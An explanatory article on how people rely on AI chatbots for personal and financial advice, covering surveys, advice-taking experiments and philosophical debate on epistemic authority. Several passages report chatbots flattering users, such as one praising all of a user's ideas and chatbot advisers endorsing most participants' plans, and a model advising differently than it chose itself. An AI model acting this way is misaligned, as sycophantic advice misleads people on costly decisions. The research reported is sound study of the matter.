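# Relying on AI for personal and financial decisions: when to trust a machine's advice

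## Who asks AI what to do, and what it means to defer

Relying on AI for a personal decision means asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini what to do about money, work, health or a relationship, and then acting on the answer. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and able to answer questions in ordinary language. About half of US adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Search and work are the most common uses, but one adult in five gets medical advice from a chatbot and one in ten gets emotional support or advice. People already have to judge when the word of a doctor, broker or friend is a good enough reason to act, and following a chatbot's advice raises the same question.

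### Advice, reliance, deference and trust

David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Dayton, Ohio, recently got a pay rise and asked ChatGPT whether to put more of the money towards paying off debt or into his Roth IRA, a US retirement account that people fund from taxed income and can later draw on tax-free. ChatGPT suggested the Roth, and Kendrick followed its advice, as WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports.

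Kendrick could have asked for information instead, such as how much he can legally contribute to a Roth IRA each year. Advice recommends an action to a particular person, so it has to combine the facts with that person's circumstances and aims. Repaying $1,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest is certain to save about $220 over a year, which few investments can match. Repaying $1,000 of a 4% loan saves $40, and a long-term investment in a tax-free account may well do better. Someone who loses sleep over debt might still reasonably repay the 4% loan before investing.

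Relying on an AI means acting on its output, whatever one believes about the AI. Kendrick relied on ChatGPT when he directed his money as it suggested. Deferring to an adviser means adopting the adviser's judgement because it is the adviser's, without having checked the reasons. Whether Kendrick deferred is harder to tell, because his bank records would look the same either way. He deferred if he moved the money because ChatGPT had recommended it, but if he compared the interest on his debt with the likely return on the Roth and came to agree, he relied on the advice without deferring to it.

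Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser is competent and will not work against you. Kendrick's trust in ChatGPT has limits. He gives it copies of his financial records but no direct access to his accounts, sees a human adviser once a year, and objects when the chatbot starts calling all his ideas great. Survey questions about trust measure this attitude, while questions about use measure only whether people ask AI for advice. Neither kind shows how often people act on the advice, or why.

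An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you to judge a subject that you have special reason to believe what it says. Whether a source qualifies depends partly on who is consulting it and on what subject. An experienced tax accountant is an epistemic authority on pension contributions for most clients, but not for an equally experienced colleague, and not on the state of a client's marriage. A chatbot, likewise, may be a far better source than its user on how a Roth IRA works but a much worse one on whether the user's job is safe.

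Authority over what to believe differs from authority over what to do, which philosophers call practical authority. A judge who orders a debtor to pay gives the debtor a reason to pay simply by issuing the order, even if the debtor knows the law better. A financial adviser can't do this. The adviser's recommendation is at most a reason to believe that one option will serve the client's aims better than another, and the client remains free to rank those aims. Questions that begin "should I" tend to mix what to believe with what to do. Part of Kendrick's question called for a forecast of returns, taxes and interest, which another party can easily know more about than he does. The rest concerned how much he minds being in debt compared with how much he wants a richer retirement. He could let another party decide that part too, but its superior knowledge of finance would not oblige him to.

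### How a chatbot produces advice

An LLM generates its advice on debts or pensions piece by piece rather than looking it up in a file of stored answers. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the model absorbs much of what that writing contains, from finance textbooks to forum posts and advertising. People, or other models standing in for them, then compare possible answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. These raters can't know how the advice will turn out, which for pensions may take thirty years to learn. Before a conversation starts, the provider (the company that trains, runs or sells access to the system) usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see and that can set the tone, rule out subjects or favour certain products. The model then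 replies to the user's message based on its training and these instructions, sometimes with the help of a web search or a calculation.

The reply therefore depends heavily on what the user thinks to mention. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Columbia, Missouri, tested this by telling a model that her husband was joining her firm and asking how to structure the business. The model confidently answered that she needed an S corporation, a form of company with some tax advantages. As she supplied more facts, it changed its answer to an LLC, another type of company. Harrison told WLRN that without her background knowledge she would have come away with the wrong information. A client with no training in the subject would probably not have known which facts were missing.

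### How many people ask

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. It found roughly 38,000, or about 6% of the filtered sample. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The rest covered personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Some of the questions carried high stakes, including those about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

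On these figures, requests for guidance about money make up well under 1% of conversations with Claude. The share of users who ever ask for such guidance must be larger, since someone who asks about a debt once in fifty chats will usually enter the sample with one of the other forty-nine. Claude's users are also an unusual group. Pew found that 6% of US adults use Claude, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT.

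Surveys can reach people regardless of which chatbot they use. The polling company Gallup, working with the financial services firm Edward Jones, asked Americans and Canadians where they had sought financial guidance in the past year. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of Americans had sought it somewhere, and 18% of that group had used AI. That works out to 13 or 14% of all US adults. About one in four Gen Z and millennial guidance-seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

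Other surveys produce very different numbers. El Issa and Renter's *Data* describes a poll for the personal finance website NerdWallet. The research company JD Power asked 4,000 US consumers about AI in *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* and did so again two months later in *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice*. It returned to the subject in *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026). Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports the results of a TD Bank survey.

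| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Power, September 2025 | 4,000 US consumers | A place they typically seek financial advice | 14% |
| Kemp (Gallup), spring 2026 | US adults who had sought financial guidance | A source of guidance in the past year | 18% |
| El Issa and Renter (NerdWallet) | More than 2,000 Americans, online | Ever used a chatbot for personal finance questions | 26% |
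| JD Power, July 2025 | 4,000 US consumers | Financial "advice or information" in the past three months | 51% |
| JD Power, May 2026 | US bank customers | Financial advice in the past three months | 53% |
| Customer Experience Dive (TD Bank), 2026 | More than 2,500 consumers | Help with managing their finances | 55% |

Much of the spread comes from wording. JD Power's two 2025 surveys were two months apart and had the same number of respondents, yet the July survey gave 51% and the September survey 14%. In July, JD Power asked whether people had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months, so a single query about what a credit score means was enough for a yes. In September, it asked where people typically seek financial advice, and someone who had tried a chatbot once or twice would have had little reason to name it. Small changes in wording matter too. Banker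 & Tradesman's *Who Still Needs a Banker’s Advice?* reports JD Power's 53% for "financial advice" alongside 40% for help from AI in managing personal finances.

Wording is unlikely to explain all of the difference. If only 49% of US adults use chatbots for any purpose, as Pew found, then 53% cannot be asking them for financial advice. Either the surveys with higher figures reached people who use AI more than the public does, or their respondents counted something other than chatbots. The second is quite possible, since 60% of adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries that appear above search results. The TD Bank survey, in which the share using AI to help manage their money rose from 10% to 55% in one year, is open to similar doubt. Gallup's figure looks like the safest guide to American adults. According to *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), the survey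 covered 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from a probability-based panel that Gallup designed to represent the population.

Asking AI for advice of some kind is already common among young people. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures are medians across countries, and the advice was about "a concern or decision", according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* They need some caution because Gallup used online samples without random selection in 14 of the 16 countries, as Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes, and because someone who has asked once may not ask habitually. Only about 20% of the young people in the United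 States, Canada and Britain used AI daily. Figures for particular kinds of advice are also lower. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans under 30 get medical advice from chatbots and 20% get emotional support or advice.

### Low trust, wide use

Most people who ask AI about money don't think highly of it. In the Gallup poll of adults, 3% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise on managing money, and no more than three in ten had at least some. About a quarter had a great deal of confidence in financial advisers, and 79% had at least some. Yet 32% of those who sought guidance had gone to a professional adviser, while 73% had done their own research on the internet.

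The gap between trust in AI and use of it is real but easy to overstate. About 30% of adults have some confidence in AI and fewer than 15% asked it for financial guidance, so everyone who asked could have had some confidence in it. But only 3% of adults express strong trust, so at least about three-quarters of those who asked must have done so without it. Confidence is higher in the generations that use AI most, at 36% among millennials and 15% among baby boomers. However, Pew found that adults under 30, who are also heavy users, are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society.

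Figures on what people do with the advice are scarcer and vary as widely as the figures on use. El Issa and Renter found that 27% of Americans who had asked a chatbot a personal finance question had acted on its advice. JD Power (2026) reported 73% in Canada, but among people who had used AI for financial advice, who were more likely to have a decision to make. In the NerdWallet poll, 20% of those who had acted said that on the most recent occasion they did so right away, with no follow-up questions, further research or human input. That is about one in twenty of all those who had asked, and it is the closest measure of deference in these surveys, though some of these people may have read the chatbot's reasons and found them convincing.

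### Why people ask

People turn to AI mainly for convenience. Half of the chatbot users in the NerdWallet poll wanted a quick answer, and 35% wanted to avoid searching through several websites. Kendrick values being able to ask at any hour, and says that being told his plans look sound calms a long-standing anxiety about money.

Cost and access matter to a smaller but substantial group. In the same poll, 22% said a chatbot was more affordable than a human expert, and 12% said they had no access to an adviser or other expert. Gallup's results fit this. Among guidance-seekers whom Gallup classed as financially stressed, 21% had used AI and 14% had worked with a professional adviser. Among the "financially fulfilled", whose finances support the life they want, 15% had used AI and 60% had worked with a professional adviser.

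Embarrassment is another reason people ask chatbots for advice. Among NerdWallet's chatbot users, 28% wanted a response free of judgement and 12% were embarrassed to ask a real person. Young people report something similar about more intimate subjects. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist and 68% for friends, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

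The Rithm Project, a US nonprofit that studies human connection, surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 18% used AI for personal and relationship support. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* (2026) describes a subgroup who say they have plenty of friends but use AI instead, because they feel they can't take their problems to anyone. One 24-year-old man in the study went back to AI after noticing that people had tired of his complaints, and said he "didn't want to keep burdening people about the same issue".

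A good human adviser may be the wrong comparison for users like these, because their realistic alternative to the chatbot is a search engine or nobody at all. Anthropic found people telling Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it, and the transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked without Claude.

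## How much weight people give to AI advice

Surveys can measure how many people say they acted on a chatbot's advice, but not what those people would have done without it. Experiments give a better estimate of that, either by recording people's views before they get the advice or by giving advice to some people and not to others.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists usually measure advice-taking in three steps. A person makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

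weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone plans to save 400 a month, a chatbot recommends 600, and the person settles on 550. The advice was 200 above the plan and the person moved 150 towards it, so the weight given to the advice is 150/200, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if the person stayed at 400, 0.5 if they chose 500, and 1 if they chose 600. If the chatbot had recommended 400, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. This is a limitation, because advice that agrees with a plan can still make someone more confident in it or more willing to carry it out.

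People tend to move only part of the way towards advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers and made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would attract. The researchers scripted all the advice but labelled each piece as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.38 to the city's system, 0.41 to the personal AI and 0.44 to the human expert.

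These averages are weak evidence that people prefer human experts. When Liu and Sinchaisri pooled all the forecasts and fitted a single weight for each adviser, they got 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. Pooling gives more influence to forecasts where the advice was far from the person's first estimate, which reversed the order. The margins of error overlap widely, and everyone met the advisers in the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking.

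People also have to get advice before they can give it any weight. In later rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only by typing a code before a timer ran out. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. This suggests that the convenience of chatbots probably matters a great deal to their total influence.

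Many personal decisions don't involve a number. When people choose between two answers, researchers count how often they switch to the adviser's answer. For practical advice, researchers ask whether people followed it. None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise, so some researchers also score people on whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

### From algorithm aversion to chatbots

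*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) recounts two seemingly conflicting results from research on older, simpler algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they would have done better to use it. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human one on structured tasks. The main difference is that the people who showed appreciation mostly hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

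Experiments with chatbots fit this explanation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and had them discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how often students switched answers.

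When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% switched if the chatbot had been right four times and 61% if it had been wrong four times. When they did not learn the correct answers, they had no way to tell how accurate the chatbot had been, so they switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (90% and 89%).

Students in these experiments had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, which made switching easy. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a harder version with 420 students, in which the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was an error. With feedback, 67% of students switched after a good record and only 21% after a bad one. Without feedback, 38% switched after a good record and 48% after a bad one, a difference small enough to be chance. Across the experiments, trust tended to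 start high and fall as students learned of errors, although seeing a good record sometimes raised it further.

Personal advice rarely comes with feedback of this kind. The result of a pension decision arrives late, and market movements obscure how good the recommendation was. Someone who takes one job over another never learns how the other would have gone. People therefore have little chance to develop the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, even when it would help them.

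Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people. In a final experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human participants in the adviser's role. Participants ended up with the chatbot's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human's in 65%. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed correctly. The result is a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot would be compared with an accountant or a doctor, because the human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. They also had to argue against their own answer about half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's.

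People do not always act on advice they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could all be due to chance.

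The content of the advice helps to explain this. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers gave the same model the decision 20 times outside these conversations, it gave the full £97 to charity every time. In conversation it adapted to the user, and 87% of the chatbot advisers endorsed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones. Advice that is close to what a person already plans to do can't change their decision much, however much they trust it.

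### A trial of advice on real problems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested what people do with AI advice about their own lives. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults who broadly matched the national population. Participants chose health, career or relationships as their topic, and most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models.

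The researchers varied three features of the chatbot. Its instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, and called for either concrete steps or general advice. Some versions also received personal information about the participant, such as demographic details and questionnaire answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight resulting combinations. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

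About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Access to personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for concrete steps made a reliable difference.

The 75% figure is much higher than the 27% of chatbot users in NerdWallet's poll who had acted on an answer about personal finance, probably in part because the trial had people talk through a problem and leave with suggestions. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The high rate among people who had only chatted about hobbies suggests that many will say they followed a chatbot's suggestion whatever it concerned.

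The figure also isn't equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.75. Someone who already planned to see a doctor and got the same advice from GPT-4o could truthfully report following it without having changed their plans. However, participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that the chatbot did more than confirm existing plans.

People did not become reliably less likely to follow AI advice as the stakes rose. An automated grader rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of participants reported following advice in the "high" and "very high" bands. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice, though this was most common for problems of moderate severity. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people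 do not rely on AI less when they have more to lose. That may be right, but the researchers could not ethically assign people to serious problems, so people with high-stakes questions may have differed in other ways. Participants may also have counted small steps as following the advice. For example, someone the chatbot encouraged to change career might have said yes after updating a CV.

Discussing a problem with the chatbot and getting its advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. At follow-up, participants whose chatbot had their personal information were doing a little better than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger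 improvements, as did people who had followed advice about hobbies. This may be because motivated people are more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

The trial also had a safeguard that ordinary chatbots may lack. A second model screened every message, and the system replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such message. The trial therefore shows that people readily follow mostly harmless advice, but not how they would respond to bad advice.

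### When the AI is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave deliberately gave people bad advice in experiments on "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Most participants had a chatbot on the screen that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation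 either way.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 14 points lower when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave round the loss to 15). These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

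The 80% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered their judgement. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come easily to mind, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway. Others may have read the explanation and been persuaded by it, which still involves reasoning, even if the reasoning is poor. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence, because Shaw and Nave randomly chose which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong.

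The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Working alone, they got 33% right, compared with 47% for those without a limit. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong. The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and it did not clearly make them worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

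In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the group without the money or feedback, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which mattered. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback has an effect on its own.

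Shaw and Nave stress that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is better than you can be the best policy. Their figures support this. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without. Had people kept using it the same way, access would have improved their scores as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The benefit disappeared for people who did well alone. In the group with bonuses and feedback, participants scored 63% with the chatbot and 64% without it. Whether a person is justified in deferring depends on how well they would do with and without the chatbot, and on what they can know about that difference.

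Reasoning puzzles are only a partial guide to life decisions. Each has a single correct answer, and mistakes have little consequence. A person deciding whether to move in with a partner has more at stake, more time to think, and is a better judge of their own preferences than any chatbot. Jones and colleagues found that people switched answers less often when they were confident in their first one, and in the donation experiment people's initial preferences strongly predicted their final choices. Both results suggest that people defer less to AI on questions about what they want.

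The puzzles may understate the danger of relying on AI for the technical parts of a personal decision. Anyone can check the price of the bat and ball with a little arithmetic, but few people can check what a chatbot tells them about how a pension withdrawal will affect their tax. If it is wrong, they may not find out until the tax bill arrives.

### What raises deference

Shaw and Nave suggest that people surrender to chatbots partly because the answers are fluent and confident, but they did not test this. Jones and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their harder experiment, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint that gave the same answer without reasons. But a conversation also contains arguments, so style may explain only part of the gap.

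*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied an AI's tone. Each of 800 participants read the AI's moral judgement of an illustrated scenario and its reasoning, into which the researchers had often inserted an error. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error, but it did not make them agree more with the verdict or trust the system more. Confident language may therefore affect people mainly by discouraging them from checking.

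Participants reported a problem in about two-thirds of explanations that contained a contradiction or an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. This is a concern for personal advice because a missing fact can change the answer, as the financial planner Danielle Harrison found.

Many chatbots now show the reasoning the model generates before answering, or a summary of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect on 752 people who played hiring managers. In the second half of the task, participants were told each candidate's "personality fit" and that the AI did not know it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they could see its reasoning (81 to 82% of cases) than when they could not (77%). As a result, they made less use of what they alone knew, which improved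 their accuracy by 18 points when the AI's reasoning was hidden but by only 15 or 16 when it was visible. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than a brief version.

Tidy reasoning can make a chatbot's advice on a job offer look complete even when the advice leaves out things the user knows about the employer or their own family.

Displayed reasoning is not always harmful, though. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Those who saw the full reasoning judged 64.5% of the answers correct, compared with 57.3% for those who saw only the answer and 58.5% for those who saw a summary of the reasoning. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their data look more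 favourable than that, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer, while both groups accepted wrong answers about equally often. With only 25 people in each group, neither interpretation is secure.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that visible reasoning makes a chatbot seem like something that could have a judgement worth adopting, but that people defer to it only if they also believe its judgement is better than their own. The argument is theoretical, but it fits ordinary experience, since we regard most people we meet as capable of thought and still wouldn't let them choose our mortgage.

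In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with more prior trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. In the UK trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. These are correlations, and experienced users may have been better at getting advice they could use. Low general trust does little to prevent deference. Most of the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment switched to the chatbot's answer the first time it differed from their own, before they had seen any record of its accuracy.

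The UK trial tested the effect of personal detail directly, by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without their information. The effect was only four percentage points. The personalised chatbot did not give more advice, so the amount of advice probably doesn't explain the effect. Its suggestions may have suited people's circumstances better, or may only have seemed to, and the trial did not separate the two. The distinction matters more as chatbots remember more. GPT-4o had only questionnaire answers to use, while a chatbot with a long memory can draw on hundreds of past conversations. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger with such a chatbot, but they did not test it.

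## When an AI's word is a good enough reason to believe

People can be right to believe an answer they can't check. Patients do this with doctors and clients with accountants, and believing a chatbot's account of a tax rule is similar. Philosophers have long discussed when such trust is reasonable, mostly with human experts in mind. They disagree mainly about what you should do with your own reasons once you have heard from a source better placed to judge.

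### From obeying to believing

The debate takes its central idea from Joseph Raz's work on political and legal authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz asked how an order could give people a reason to act when rational people are supposed to follow their own judgement. He answered that authority is justified when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. They should then let the directive replace their own assessment, because the authority has already taken their reasons into account and weighing them again would count them twice.

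One of Raz's examples concerns a financial adviser who is better than you at judging when to sell shares. You could follow every recommendation, or you could treat each one as one consideration among others and sometimes overrule it. Because the adviser is better, overruling will on the whole make your results worse. Philosophers call this the track-record argument.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the same reasoning to belief. On her account, another person's belief has authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. On this pre-emption view, the fact that the authority believes something replaces your other reasons for or against believing it. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, that the authority's word also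 counts whatever its content. If your accountant had called a pension withdrawal tax-free instead of taxable, you would have had just as much reason to believe that.

Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but objects to this defence of it. An investor can only sell or hold, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids error. So when you and an expert disagree, suspending judgement may sometimes be better than adopting the expert's view. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that you will still do best by following the expert in either case. That reply works only if the source indicates when the evidence is inconclusive. A chatbot that gives a definite answer regardless of the evidence would not give its user that signal.

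Later defenders narrowed the view. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann hold that an authority's judgement "screens off" your own evidence, so it is irrational to keep using that evidence, but only if it belongs to the authority's subject and you have no reason to think the authority ignored it. Hexsel reconstructs their argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose a tax expert is 80% confident that a withdrawal is taxable. If you give your own evidence any weight, you will end up with a different figure. But you have good reason to think the expert assessed the evidence better than you can, so you would be adopting a figure you expect to be less accurate.

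### Lackey's objections

Jennifer Lackey rejects pre-emption even in its narrower forms. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues that as a general policy we should neither always replace our reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. One difficulty with pre-emption is that experts sometimes get things outrageously wrong. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of trusted experts who announce that millstones will rain on your area tomorrow. Nearly everyone agrees that you shouldn't believe them, but if their word had replaced all your other reasons, you would have no reason left to doubt them.

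Hexsel describes an example from Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), in which an American gynaecologist used his medical standing to assault patients over 30 years. When a worried patient asks about the procedure, the doctor assures her that it is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so the pre-emption view seems to imply that she should set aside her own reasons for alarm and take his word.

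Hexsel replies that the view covers what an authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. That seems right, but it also limits how much the pre-emption view can help anyone seeking advice. A client hears an adviser's words and has to judge separately whether they express the adviser's real opinion, which requires the kind of evidence that Lackey wants to protect. With a chatbot, it isn't even clear what would count as its real opinion. In the donation experiment described earlier, the model gave far more when it decided alone than it suggested to the people it talked to.

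Lackey and other critics favour the total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is one strong reason to weigh with all the others you have. Lackey compares a good expert to an adviser, whose guidance you assess, rather than an authority whose verdict you simply adopt. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that the rival view, pre-emption, has awkward results when you and the authority already share a belief, perhaps for the same reasons, because you would have to discard your own grounds for something you were right about.

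### A worked example

Suppose you want to know whether a particular pension withdrawal will be taxed, and at first yes and no seem equally likely. You get questions like this right 60% of the time and a chatbot gets them right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Your errors are independent, so neither of you is more likely to be wrong when the other is.

You think the withdrawal is tax-free and the chatbot's answer is that it's taxable. Exactly one of you is right. The chance that the chatbot is right and you are wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability that the chatbot is right, given that you disagree, is therefore:

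0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73

On either view, you should believe the chatbot. If you pre-empt, you will be 80% confident in its answer, because you have set your own opinion aside. If you weigh everything, you will be 73% confident. That difference could affect whether you check with an accountant, if a mistake would be expensive and the accountant's time would cost little.

Now suppose you have unusually good evidence, a letter from the pension company, and that with evidence like this you are right 90% of the time. The chance that you are right and the chatbot is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If you disagree with the chatbot, weighing all the evidence therefore favours your answer, with a probability of 0.18/0.26, or 69%. But if you pre-empt without exceptions, always letting the chatbot's answer replace your own reasoning, you will still follow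 the chatbot.

| Situation | Confidence in the chatbot's answer if you pre-empt | Confidence in the chatbot's answer if you weigh everything |
|---|---|---|
| You are 60% reliable and agree with it | 80% | 86% |
| You are 60% reliable and disagree | 80% | 73% |
| You are 90% reliable and disagree | 80% | 31% |

Constantin and Grundmann can avoid the result in the last row, which seems to clearly favor the total evidence view. If the chatbot never saw the letter, you have reason to think it didn't consider that evidence, so its answer doesn't screen the letter off. Their view and Lackey's differ only if the chatbot took the letter into account and still disagreed with you. In that case it's much less clear that you are 90% reliable, since the better judge has read the same letter and come to another conclusion.

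A defender of pre-emption can also question whether people know when their evidence is strong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, points out that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Suppose you feel sure of your answer to one question in five. If you are right on 90% of those, overruling the chatbot on them and following it on the rest raises your overall accuracy from 80% to 82%. If you feel just as sure but are right only 70% of the time, the same policy lowers your accuracy to 78%. So the case for weighing all the evidence depends on people being able to tell whether their own evidence is good or they only feel certain.

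The numbers also change if your errors and the chatbot's are not independent. For example, you might both have picked up the same outdated rule from the same popular websites. With independent errors, a 60% reliable person and an 80% reliable chatbot are both wrong on 8% of questions. If they are instead both wrong on about 13%, the probability that a shared answer is right falls from 86% to 80%, and the probability that the chatbot is right when you disagree rises from 73% to 80%. If you were never right when the chatbot was wrong, any disagreement would mean that you had made the error.

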